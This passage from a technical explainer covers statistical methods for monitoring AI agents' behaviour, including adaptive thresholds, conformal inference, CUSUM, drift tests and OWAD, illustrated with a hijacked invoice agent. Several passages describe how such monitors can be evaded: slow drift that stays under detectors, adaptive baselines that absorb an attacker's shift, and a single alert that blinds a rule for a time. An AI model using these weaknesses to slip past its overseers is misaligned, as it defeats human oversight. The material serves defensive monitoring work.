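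Suppose the invoice agent's sessions average 20 tool calls and 10,000 tokens, with standard deviations of 4 and 2,000 and a correlation of 0.9, because longer sessions use more of both. A session with 28 calls and 14,000 tokens is two standard deviations above average on both measurements, and its D² is about 4. A session with 28 calls and only 6,000 tokens is two standard deviations above average on calls and two below on tokens, and its D² is 80. If the two measurements are jointly normal, 0.135% of harmless sessions exceed a D² of 13.2. A rule with that limit would flag only the second session, while two separate rules set at three standard deviations would flag neither.

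The second session may still be harmless, for example if the agent has started to call its tools through small programs it writes itself. The method relies on stable correlations, which a new feature can suddenly change. It also needs more data than separate rules do, because the covariance matrix for 15 measurements has 120 distinct entries to estimate.

### Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring

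These pieces come together in Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM), a method that Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, designed specifically for AI agents. AMDM reads logs of agents' actions, tool calls and user feedback, and turns them into about 15 metrics. It groups the metrics into five "axes": capability and efficiency, robustness, safety and ethics, the experience of human users, and economic impact. At each time step the software does the following:

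1. It updates each metric's rolling mean and standard deviation, by default over 80 values, and expresses the newest value as a number of standard deviations from the mean.
2. It combines these numbers into one score S(t) for each axis and updates that axis's exponentially weighted average: θ(t) = λS(t) + (1−λ)θ(t−1), with λ = 0.25 by default.
3. It raises an alert for the axis if S(t) differs from θ(t) by more than k rolling standard deviations.
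4. It updates the mean and covariance of the five axis scores, computes the Mahalanobis distance of the current scores, and raises a joint alert if D² exceeds 15.1. For five jointly normal scores, this should happen about 1% of the time.

θ works as a baseline, although Shukla calls it an adaptive threshold. The actual threshold is the distance allowed around θ. The 1% rate would be high for a busy agent. If the invoice agent's monitor ran these steps once per session, the joint test alone would produce about 100 false alerts a day. Shukla reports fewer false positives than with static thresholds, mostly in simulations.

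The order of the steps matters. AMDM updates the average with the new score and only then compares the two, so the baseline has already moved towards the value under test. Substituting the formula for θ(t) shows by how much:

S(t) − θ(t) = (1−λ)(S(t) − θ(t−1))

With λ = 0.25, every deviation shrinks by a quarter before the software checks it, so a multiplier of 3 works like a multiplier of 4. If the invoice rule made the same mistake, its effective limit would be 36 calls instead of 32, and it would catch 40% instead of 77% of the hijacked sessions that average 35 calls.

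Calibrating the rule on real data will partly undo this. Shukla recommends a "quiet period" of normal operation in which the engineer picks the parameters that give the desired false positive rate, which would lead to a smaller k. The problem returns if someone takes k from a textbook or later changes λ. Shukla found that values of λ between 0.2 and 0.3 worked well. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the effective multiplier from 1.25k to 1.43k, so a change meant only to speed up learning also makes the rule less sensitive.

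Step 1 has a similar flaw, since each metric's newest value is included in the mean and standard deviation used to score it. An explainer from Statistics By Jim states that none of n values can be more than (n−1)/√n standard deviations from their mean. With ten values the maximum is 2.85, so a rule set at three standard deviations could never raise an alert. With AMDM's 80 values the maximum is 8.8, which is rarely a problem, though a session with 4,000 tool calls would score hardly higher than one with 400.

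Comparing first and updating afterwards fixes both flaws. It also lets the software keep a flagged value out of the baseline. In *TrackShield* (2026), a monitor for computer-vision systems that follow moving objects in video, a frame normally enters the weighted average only if its anomaly score is below the limit.

Keeping flagged values out of the baseline protects it from single outliers, but it can delay adaptation to a large legitimate change. If the invoice agent's mean jumped to 40 calls instead of 28, about 98% of its harmless sessions would exceed the limit of 32. The software would exclude those sessions and update the baseline only from the remaining few, which had unusually low call counts.

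### Thresholds for very rare events

A percentile cannot measure how rare a value is if no value that large has occurred yet. Dike builders face the same problem, and statisticians developed extreme value theory for them after the 1953 storm flood in the Netherlands. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque et al., 2017) uses the theory to set alert thresholds.

The method uses only the tail of the data. For most common distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high level t follow approximately one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data looks like. A curve in this family has a scale s and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. The threshold that a share q of all values should exceed is

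z ≈ t + (s/ξ) × [(qn/N)^(−ξ) − 1]

where n is the number of values so far and N is the number above t. When ξ is close to zero, the formula becomes z ≈ t + s × ln(N/(qn)).

Siffer and colleagues set t at the 98th percentile. For the invoice agent before the jump, t is 28.2 calls, and 20 of the first 1,000 sessions exceed it, by 1.47 calls on average. With ξ near zero and q = 0.135%, the formula gives a threshold of 32.2, close to the exact value of 32. The calculation used 1,000 sessions and did not assume that the data is normally distributed.

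For much rarer events, the threshold depends heavily on ξ. At a rate of one session in 100,000, a ξ of 0 gives a threshold of about 39 calls and a ξ of 0.3 gives about 71. An estimate of ξ from only 20 sessions has a typical error of about 0.2, so 20 sessions are hardly enough to tell the two values apart. An engineer should check how many large values the estimate is based on, because the formula produces a threshold even when there are very few.

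SPOT, the streaming version, first fits the curve to about 1,000 values, which need no labels. After that, a new value above z raises an alert and stays out of the model. A value between t and z joins the list of large values, and SPOT refits the curve and recomputes z. A value below t only increases the count n.

SPOT assumes that the distribution never changes, which fails whenever somebody upgrades an agent's model. A second version, DSPOT, subtracts the average of the last d unflagged values from each new value and applies SPOT to the difference. This lets the level move, but DSPOT still assumes that the scatter around it keeps the same distribution. When Siffer and colleagues ran DSPOT on satellite measurements of a magnetic field, the large values at first lay mostly above the trend and later mostly below it. The upper threshold stayed too high because DSPOT kept every earlier peak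 in its list. Keeping only the most recent peaks would be a simple fix.

Siffer and colleagues also tested SPOT on recorded network traffic, where it monitored the share of packets that open new connections. With q set to one in 10,000, it detected 86% of the attack traffic with a false positive rate below 4%. That false positive rate is far higher than q, probably because q applies to 50-millisecond intervals while the reported rates count individual traffic flows, and flagging an interval flags every harmless flow in it.

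### Adaptive conformal inference

Extreme value theory still requires future data to behave like past data. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a method that drops this requirement and adjusts its threshold based on its past errors.

Self-tuning rules can start from conformal prediction, which judges a new score by its rank among earlier ones. A rule can then flag scores that rank in the most extreme share α. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that a harmless event has at most a probability α of raising an alert if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A baseline shift breaks exchangeability, so this limit on false alerts is no longer guaranteed.

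Gibbs and Candès add one line to the method:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

The target α stays fixed, while the working value α(t) changes. The software sets the threshold at the 1 − α(t) percentile of recent scores. The term err(t) is 1 if the latest outcome fell outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. In a monitor, an outcome outside the range triggers an alert, so each alert raises the threshold and each quiet session lowers it slightly.

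The guarantee holds for every number of steps T and for any data whatever, including data that an attacker chooses:

|(1/T) × Σ err(t) − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (γT)

Multiplying both sides by T shows that the total number of alerts never differs from the target number by more than a constant. For the invoice rule's target of 0.135% and γ = 0.005, the step size in Gibbs and Candès's experiments, the constant is about 201. On the first day the target is 13 or 14 alerts, so the guarantee allows anything from none to 214. The guarantee keeps the total within 10% of the target only after about 149 days, when the target reaches about 2,000 alerts.

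The proof relies on α(t) staying bounded. If α(t) falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite, no session can raise an alert, and α(t) has to rise again. If it goes above one, every session raises an alert and α(t) has to fall. Because α(t) is bounded, the sum of its corrections is too, so the alert count stays close to its target.

This mechanism can leave a rule temporarily unable to raise alerts. With the invoice rule's numbers, a single alert lowers α(t) from 0.00135 to about −0.0036, and each session without an alert adds back only 0.00000675. For the next 540 sessions, or about 78 minutes, no session can raise an alert, even one with 4,000 tool calls. The long-run guarantee still holds. A step size ten times smaller would keep a single alert from disabling the rule, but the guarantee would then allow the total to be off by about 2,000 alerts instead of 201.

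Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility and of county vote totals on the night of the 2020 US election, with a target error of 10%. In both cases the true value arrived soon after the forecast, so err(t) recorded a real mistake. They did not design the method to catch attackers, and in a monitor err(t) records only that an alert went off. The guarantee therefore fixes how often the rule raises alerts, whether or not the events are harmful, so anywhere from none to all of the alerts could be for harmless events.

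A rule can meet the same guarantee without looking at the data. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "Trivial Predictor" that alternates between accepting everything and accepting nothing on a fixed cycle. The monitoring equivalent is a rule that raises an alert on every tenth session, whatever happens in it, for an alert rate of exactly 10%. Adaptive conformal inference works much better in practice because its scores rank sessions by how unusual they are, but the guarantee would hold even if the scores were uninformative.

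Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, worked out how much warning such a rule gives after a lasting change. The analysis uses a close relative of the method that adjusts the threshold q directly:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(e(t) − α)

Here e(t) is 1 if there was an alert, and η is the step size in the units of the measurement. If behaviour shifts upwards by δ and stays there, the rule raises δ/η extra alerts in total, to within one, and then returns to its usual rate. With η = 0.1 calls, the invoice agent's jump of eight calls would cause about 80 extra alerts, no matter how long the new behaviour lasted. In Atarmla's simulations with η = 0.05, a step of three units caused exactly 60 extra alarms in every run.

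If the change is legitimate, 80 alerts is a small burden compared with 1,587 a day. If an attacker caused the jump, those 80 alerts are the only evidence of it that will ever appear in the alert count, and a slow rise would leave even less evidence.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) shows a related effect in a language model that retrieves documents to answer multiple-choice questions. For each question, the method produced a set of plausible answers from ten options, with a target of missing the right one 10% of the time. With a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose from 12.6% without a shift to 23.6% after a harmful shift in computer-science questions. With the adaptive method, it rose only from 10.1% to 10.2%. The adaptive method held its target by producing larger sets, with 8.54 answers on average compared with 7.71. An operator who looked only at its miss rate would have seen almost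 no sign of the shift, though the size of the sets was a clue.

A constant step size also has a drawback when nothing is changing. The threshold moves after every observation, so the chance of an alert keeps fluctuating around its target even on perfectly stable data, as Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) point out in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. They asked how tightly a method can control the long-run average on any data without losing accuracy on stable data. Suppose the permitted gap between the actual and target rates shrinks in proportion to T^(−β). When β is at most ½, a well-designed method can adapt without making errors on stable data build up at a faster rate, but above ½ a faster rate is unavoidable. The method of Gibbs and Candès has β = 1, the strictest level that Gui and colleagues consider. An organisation that mainly wants a steady rule could accept a looser long-run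 guarantee.

### Seasonal patterns

The three-day peak at month-end is predictable, so a rule should account for it in advance. Lengthening the window helps only a little. Shukla advises making the window at least as long as a typical cycle, which is about 30 days for the invoice agent. The window's mean is then 20.8 and its standard deviation about 4.7, which gives a limit of 34.8. The rule would still raise about 450 false alerts on each month-end day, and on ordinary days it would catch only 52% of the hijacked sessions that average 35 calls.

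Separate baselines work better. If the software compares month-end days only with earlier month-ends, the limit is 40 on those days and 32 on all others. However, the month-end baseline learns more slowly. With λ = 0.1 and one update per month-end, it needs 14 months to adapt as far as a daily baseline does in 14 days. Weekly cycles raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Splitting the week into 168 hours leaves about 1,700 sessions for each hour after four weeks. That is plenty for estimating a mean, but only about two of those sessions would lie above the 99.865th percentile.

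*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for industrial signals that finds a signal's cycle automatically. The method forecasts each measurement and compares the forecast's error with past errors. It learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each past error, to keep the false alarm rate accurate over time. On a periodic signal, errors from the same phase of earlier cycles received the largest weights.

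The false alarm rate then has an upper limit of α plus a drift term, which grows when the heavily weighted errors come from a different distribution than the current one. Computing this term requires knowing how far the distribution has moved, so the limit is more useful for designing weights than for promising a customer a specific false alarm rate.

Giving most past data a low weight also leaves less data to compare new events with. If the weights add up to W, the method cannot rate any event as rarer than 1/(W+1). If only twenty month-end days counted, each at full weight, this limit would be 4.8%, and a rule set to flag the rarest 1% of events could never raise an alert. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) calls this "resolution collapse" and reports conditions in which standard weighted methods detected nothing. The usual remedy of adding randomness makes decisions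 inconsistent, so the paper proposes an alternative that restored some detection.

### The first days of a new agent

Every formula needs a starting value, which keeps affecting the baseline after later updates. In an exponentially weighted average with λ = 0.1, the starting value still has a weight of 23% after 14 updates. With daily updates, if an engineer guesses 30 calls for an agent that makes 20, the baseline is still 2.3 calls too high after two weeks.

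Systems differ in how they handle the period before a baseline is ready. *TrackShield* sets each signal's anomaly score to zero until it has collected a minimum number of samples, so a new deployment produces no anomaly alerts but is also unprotected. Salesforce's monitor raises alerts from the start, and its analysts tolerate about 14 days of noisy alerts. A busy agent can reach a minimum number of samples within hours, so that requirement alone is not enough. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends a representative period that covers peak hours, off-peak hours and seasonal variation. An agent with a month-end peak therefore needs at least a month, and anything it does wrong in that month becomes part of its baseline.

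A new agent can borrow a baseline from similar agents in the meantime. A standard statistical formula blends its own average with the average of its class:

b = (n × own average + m × class average) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of sessions the new agent has completed, and m is the variance between sessions of one agent divided by the variance between the agents' true averages. Suppose the agents in a class average 20 calls per session, their individual averages differ with a standard deviation of 2, and each agent's sessions vary with a standard deviation of 4. Then m = 16/4 = 4, so the class average has the same weight as four of the agent's own sessions. If a new agent averages 26 calls in its first five sessions, its baseline is 23.3. A limit three standard deviations above that, allowing for uncertainty in the baseline, is about 36. After 100 sessions, the agent's own data has 96%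 of the weight.

This avoids much of the damage from simple pooling. When the invoice agent shared one baseline with an agent that averaged 40 calls, its limit rose to 62. The variance between those two agents is 100, so m is only 0.16, and one of the invoice agent's own sessions counts about six times as much as the class. The formula gives the class heavy weight only when its agents are alike. It needs enough established agents to estimate how alike they are, and two are too few.

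Martinez Gil and colleagues make their forecasts with foundation models that other developers have trained on large collections of time series from many fields. The monitor can therefore forecast a new signal reasonably well without any training of its own. The software still has to collect forecast errors from the new signal before it can identify unusually large ones, and with a target of 1% it needs at least 99 errors.

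## How can a monitor tell that its baseline is out of date?

An anomaly test checks whether one event is unusual, while a shift test checks whether the whole stream of events has moved away from the baseline. The two tests often give different results. The invoice agent's baseline has a mean of 20 tool calls per session and a standard deviation of 4, so a session of 21 calls is ordinary. But if 10,000 sessions in a day average 21 calls, that is evidence of a shift, because chance alone would move the average by only about 0.04. A single session with 200 calls is a clear anomaly but hardly any evidence that the stream has changed.

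Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, measured how an outdated baseline can affect a monitor of AI agents. Dubey calibrated the monitor on healthy runs of an agent built on a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, then applied it to an agent with the same tasks and tools that ran on Llama 3.1 8B. The monitor raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs and scored 0.527 at ranking failed runs above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recalibrating it on the Llama agent's healthy runs raised that score to 0.885.

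When normal activity drops, there is no flood of alarms to make the outdated baseline obvious, so without a shift test nobody has a reason to check it.

### Cumulative sums

A rule that judges each measurement separately discards what the previous ones showed. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of deviations instead, as lecture slides from the University of the Aegean explain:

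S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the number of standard deviations between the newest measurement and the baseline mean. The software subtracts a small amount k, called the slack, at each step so that the total keeps returning to zero under ordinary variation. The test raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds a limit h. The statistics software SigmaXL uses k = 0.5 and h = 5 by default, which are suited to detecting a shift of one standard deviation.

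Suppose the monitor averages the invoice agent's calls over groups of 16 sessions, each about 2.3 minutes of work. The standard deviation of a group's average is 4/√16 = 1 call, so z is the average minus 20.

| Group | Average calls | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 19.4 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 21.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 20.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 21.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
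| 6 | 21.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 22.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.2 |

The seventh group takes the total past 5 and triggers the alarm, although no group is even three standard deviations from the baseline. The total was last at zero after group 2, so the shift probably began with group 3. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) describes the same backtracking rule in a method for spotting text that an attacker has added to the end of a prompt.

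Engineers choose k and h by the average run length, the expected number of measurements before an alarm. According to SAS, this should be long while the process is on target and short after a shift. If the data is independent and normally distributed, k = 0.5 and h = 5 give a false alarm about every 930 groups, or every day and a half for the invoice agent. A rise of one call triggers an alarm after about 10 groups, or 24 minutes. Raising h to 10.5 reduces false alarms to about one a year and lengthens the delay to only 49 minutes. By comparison, a rule that flags any group three standard deviations above the mean takes 44 groups to detect the same rise and gives a false alarm every 741 groups.

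This trade-off is so favourable because the delay grows roughly in proportion to h, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) points to a lower bound on the delay for any method at a given false alarm rate, which CUSUM approaches as false alarms become rare.

These figures depend on an accurate baseline. If the true mean is 20.5 and the monitor uses 20, the test with h = 5 gives an alarm every 38 groups, or about every hour and a half. The month-end peak would also trigger an alarm unless the software first subtracts the expected pattern. Detecting downward shifts requires a separate total. Dubey's monitor, which applies CUSUM within each run, also keeps separate totals for an agent's text, its uncertainty about each token and its actions. Averaging the three could hide a change in one.

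The Page-Hinkley test is a close relative that does not need a baseline mean in advance. It compares each value with the running mean of all values so far:

m(t) = Σ (x(i) − x̄(i) − δ), with an alarm when m(t) − min m > λ

The sum runs over every measurement i up to t, x̄(i) is the running mean at that point, and min m is the lowest value the sum has reached. The allowance δ and the limit λ serve the same purposes as k and h, with the same trade-off. The two tests would be identical if the running mean stayed fixed, but an early change pulls the mean towards the new level, which weakens the evidence of the change. If the agent's behaviour shifts after ten groups, the running mean will have moved halfway to the new level ten groups later.

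### Adaptive windows

CUSUM signals a change but does not update the baseline. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, a method that does both. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values that grows while the data is stable and shrinks when the data changes, so users don't have to guess the right window length.

After each new value, ADWIN considers the ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the means of the two parts differ by more than ε for any cut, it drops the older part. For values between 0 and 1,

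ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The two parts contain n₀ and n₁ values, n is their total, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm at each check.

Suppose the invoice agent hands 10% of its sessions to a person, and the window holds five days of sessions. With δ = 0.002, a jump to 30% takes about 230 sessions to detect, or 33 minutes. A rise to 15%, a quarter as large, takes about 4,000 sessions, or nearly ten hours. Making δ ten times smaller lengthens both delays by only 12–14%. The guarantee on false alarms is weak for a busy agent, though, because with 10,000 checks a day, δ = 0.002 allows 20 false alarms daily on average. The formula is conservative, so the real number is usually far lower.

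After a cut, the window contains only the new behaviour. A program that uses this window as its baseline therefore treats every large change as normal as soon as it detects it. The detection protects people only if the program also reports the cut and somebody investigates.

### Old data against new

A two-sample test compares a batch of old data with a batch of new data. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that two such comparisons have become standard in commercial tools for monitoring language models: the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for continuous measurements and the Population Stability Index for categories.

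The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, meaning the shares of old and new values that lie below the same point. With n old and m new values, the test signals a shift at the 5% level when

D > 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm))

A two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can reveal changes that don't affect the mean. If vaguer requests widen the invoice agent's standard deviation from 4 to 6 calls, a CUSUM on the mean is of little use. But the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions, D, is about 0.097. The test can detect a gap of that size with about 400 sessions in each batch, or an hour of new data.

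A larger new batch makes the test more sensitive but delays the result. A stricter significance level reduces false alarms but requires more data. At the 5% level, an hourly test would raise about 440 false alarms a year even if behaviour never changed. Large batches can also trigger alarms over trivial changes. With 10,000 sessions on each side, an increase of 0.2 calls is usually enough, and few teams would care about a change that small.

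The Population Stability Index adds up (p − q) × ln(p/q) over all categories, where q is a category's old share and p its new share. Many teams treat values below 0.1 as stable. Suppose an agent's calls used to be 60% searches, 30% reads and 10% payments, and are now 50%, 30% and 20%. The index is 0.09, so these teams would treat the calls as stable even though the share of payments has doubled. The 0.1 limit does not correspond to a fixed false alarm rate, and the index gives no extra weight to the categories that can do the most damage.

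The choice of old data matters as much as the choice of statistic. If the invoice agent's mean rises by 0.01 calls a day, comparing each day with the previous one will miss the change, even though it adds up to 3.65 calls in a year. Comparing each day with a reference baseline, which has been reviewed and stays fixed, will show a difference of 0.2 calls after 20 days. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) describes an attacker who alters sensor readings in an industrial control system so slowly that neither the intrusion detector nor the drift detector raises an alarm.

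### Testing a language model's outputs

Two-sample tests can also detect a change in the model behind an agent. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour. Their test uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token. It averages each token's log probability over several replies from each of two dates, then takes the mean absolute difference between the dates. It then shuffles the replies into two random groups many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the one between the dates.

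In laboratory tests on five open models, this method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 benchmark questions. In the field study, hourly tests of 189 endpoints at the 5% level would have given more than 200 false alarms a day, so the researchers did not rely on p-values. They flagged a change only when the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

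Most providers do not return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only the reply itself. B3IT searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. At a temperature of zero, the setting with the least randomness, an unchanged model keeps giving both answers when such a prompt is repeated. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, after which only one answer appears.

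The delay and the false alarm rate depend on the number of repeats. With three repeats of one prompt, an unchanged model that picks each answer half the time would give three identical replies in 25% of checks. B3IT therefore combines five prompts. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, counting a change only if it lasted at least four days, and found changes on eight. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

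These methods test the model rather than the agent, so a change they detect may not explain a shift in the agent's tool calls.

A more ambitious approach lets software choose what to compare as data arrives. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, treat monitoring as a series of bets. Before each new text, the software chooses a score that it expects to be higher if the stream has changed, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. The return r(t) is the new text's score minus the average score of a fixed set of older texts, and the accumulated evidence is

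M(t) = (1 + M(t−1)) × (1 + λ r(t))

where λ is the size of the bet. If nothing has changed, the average return is about zero, however cleverly the software picks its scores. An alarm at M(t) ≥ 1/α then gives an average of at least 1/α texts between false alarms. The proof requires a large set of older texts, but 30 were enough in the experiments. When the researchers raised the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned atmosphere from 52% to 88%, a version in which a language model proposed the questions was almost as fast as one that knew the true change in advance.

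### OWAD

If the monitor is itself a neural network that has learned what is normal, more work remains after a shift is detected. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents OWAD, a four-step method for such monitors. OWAD was built for network traffic, system logs and login records, not for AI agents.

OWAD first calibrates the detector's outputs by replacing each with its rank among outputs for normal events, so raw outputs of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 become 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. It fits a rising curve through the old data, which leaves the order of events unchanged. Detectors often give nearly every normal event an output between 0.9 and 1.0. In a histogram with five equal bins, these outputs would all fall in the top bin both before and after a shift. Calibrated old data fills the five bins evenly, which makes a change much easier to see. On network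 traffic from two different years, a test of the raw outputs missed the difference (p = 0.13), while a test of the calibrated outputs gave a p-value that rounds to zero.

The software's shift test compares a histogram of old calibrated outputs, P, with one of new outputs, Q. It measures the gap between them with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P × ln(P/Q), then shuffles the old and new samples together 1,000 times and recomputes the divergence each time to get a p-value. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a shift. With three or fewer bins the test can miss real shifts, and with more than 30 it reacts to trivial ones.

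**Selection of samples.** OWAD gives every old and new sample a weight between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights to minimise

L = L(accuracy) + λ₁ L(labelling) + λ₂ L(certainty)

The accuracy term is small when the chosen samples together reproduce the new distribution. The labelling term favours old samples over new ones because people have already reviewed them. The certainty term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The result is a short list of new samples that account for the shift and a list of old samples that no longer represent normal behaviour. OWAD also adds every new sample whose output lies outside the old range. A person then reviews the new samples and removes any real anomalies.

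**Adaptation.** Finally, the software retrains the detector on the approved samples, with a penalty for changing its parameters:

L′ = L(detector) + λ₃ Σ Ωᵢ (θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

Here θᵢ and θᵢ* are a parameter's old and new values, and Ωᵢ measures how much the parameter matters for old samples that are still valid. The detector can forget outdated behaviour and keep the rest. This is the biggest difference between OWAD and a rolling window, which drops data based only on age.

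The shift test uses only the detector's outputs, so it cannot find a change that leaves their distribution the same. The adaptation is also only as good as the review in the third step. Han and colleagues left the effects of wrong labels and deliberate attacks to future work.

In a test on logs from the control system of a Chinese power grid, OWAD found shifts on two of the three devices described. Analysts traced one to a large change in the number of users and in the use of a file-transfer service, and the other to a system update that changed the order in which services started. They could see where to look from OWAD's list of samples, but they needed to know the system to work out the reason.

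### Why a shift test cannot identify harm

A shift test, like the formulas that update a baseline, gives the same result whether an approved tool or a hijacker adds eight calls to every session. A smaller p-value is stronger evidence that behaviour has changed, but it does not show whether the change is dangerous. Han and colleagues likewise note that without labels, anomaly detectors cannot distinguish a change in normal behaviour from a real anomaly.

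Zhou and colleagues ran adaptive tests on notes that an AI scribe had drafted for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after a known model update. The tests detected the change quickly. The version that proposed its own questions showed that doctors made fewer edits to restructure notes or remove unnecessary content after the update. The alarm was statistically correct, but many of the rheumatologists said that the update had improved the notes.

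A useful follow-up is to run a fixed set of requests through the old and new versions of the system. *RADE* recommends this after every update, along with a fresh set that represents changed conditions. If the two versions behave alike on the fixed requests but live behaviour has changed, the cause is more likely to be the users or their work. A difference in outcome shows which requests somebody should inspect, but it is not in itself a failure. Comparing outcomes such as "answered" and "refused" will miss changes in what the answers contain.

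### Evidence from outside the measurements

Release records are usually the quickest thing to check. Hirschberg (2026), in *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, proposes comparing each shift with recorded deployments, then checking whether the agent's other behaviour and its use of computing resources stayed normal. Hirschberg is a co-founder of ARMO, which sells a monitor of this kind, and offers scenarios instead of measurements. In one scenario, an agent uses a new access role two hours after an approved release. The release only revised a prompt, and a prompt revision does not normally require a new role, so the release does not explain the change despite the timing.

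A harmful change can also arrive inside an approved release. Suppose an update to the invoice agent adds the supplier-lookup tool, and the tool's code also copies bank details to an outside server. The release record would account for the extra calls. Matching shifts to releases by date is weak evidence for a team that releases daily, because every shift will coincide with a release. The lack of a record can be just as misleading. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. A customer whose agent shifted during that time would have found nothing in its own release log to explain the shift.

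Permission changes can help explain new behaviour, since an agent that suddenly reads payroll data may have received access to it that morning. But many agents have more access than they use. Hirschberg gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a wide range of data stores but normally reads only three tables. A hijacker could make it read a fourth without changing any permission. The invoice agent needs suppliers' bank details for its ordinary work, so its permissions would not need to change for somebody to use it to steal those details.

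If twenty agents on the same model all start behaving differently on the same afternoon, a change at the provider is a better explanation than twenty separate attacks. But the change could still be harmful. The altered Grok prompts that xAI blamed on rogue employees reached many users at once. A poisoned tool shared by all twenty agents could also make them change together. An agent that changes alone has not necessarily been attacked, since it may be the first to receive a staged release.

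Reading the sessions themselves provides the most direct evidence, but it is the slowest to collect. Random samples often miss rare harm. If 10 of the invoice agent's 10,000 daily sessions are hijacked, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one. Selecting the sessions that account for the shift, as OWAD does, improves the odds if the harm is part of the shift, but not if it only happens at the same time.

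Reviewers also make mistakes, and automated ones can miss some kinds of failure more often than others. When Dubey used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge agent runs, it caught 55% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. It caught every case in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which corrupted content had entered the agent's context. A team worried about poisoned documents therefore could not rely on a clean report from such a judge.

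### Choosing a response

When the invoice agent's mean jumps from 20 calls to 28, its owners can keep the old baseline, widen the threshold, start a new baseline, or run both baselines together.

Keeping the baseline makes sense while the change is unexplained, or if it will soon reverse, as a month-end peak does. But it produces 1,587 false alarms a day for as long as the new behaviour lasts. A team that cannot review that many may start to ignore all of them, so keeping the baseline is rarely a good plan for more than a few days.

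Widening the threshold from 32 to 40 immediately brings false alarms back to about 13 a day. A new baseline with a mean of 28 would give the same upper limit, but the two responses treat unusually low values differently. With the new baseline, a monitor that alerts in both directions would accept anything from 16 to 40 calls. If it kept the old mean of 20 and widened the margin to 20 calls on each side, it would accept anything from 0 to 40, so a session that stopped after two calls would no longer trigger an alert. A widened threshold also tends to stay in place after the reason for it has gone. If the agent later returns to 20 calls a session, the limit of 40 will be five standard deviations above the mean.

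A new baseline is the right response to a lasting change that somebody has explained and checked. Computing one takes little time (Dubey's monitor learns from a set of healthy runs in 1.7 seconds), but collecting runs that are known to be healthy takes much longer. Starting from scratch also discards old data that may still be valid, such as the pattern of earlier month-ends.

If a monitor runs both baselines side by side, reviewers can read a sample of the sessions on which they disagree before deciding whether to accept the new limit. About 1,570 sessions a day fall into this group. They have 33 to 40 calls each, which raises an alert under the old baseline but not the new one. Analysts can handle sessions above 40 calls first, since both baselines flag them. This works best if the software stores the full list of disagreements, so that reviewers who find one hijacked session can look for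 others like it.

During a staged release, the monitor should choose the baseline by version. Sessions from the old version keep the limit of 32 calls, and only those from the new version get 40. Otherwise, a hijacked session on the old version that made 38 calls would pass under the new version's limit.

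## What happens when rules learn from false positives?

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its detection rule flags nine of the ten. With a false positive rate of 1%, the rule also flags about 1,000 harmless sessions, so a reviewer who opens an alert has less than a 1% chance of finding harm. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rule flags about 100 harmless sessions along with the same nine harmful ones, and the chance is still only about 8%.

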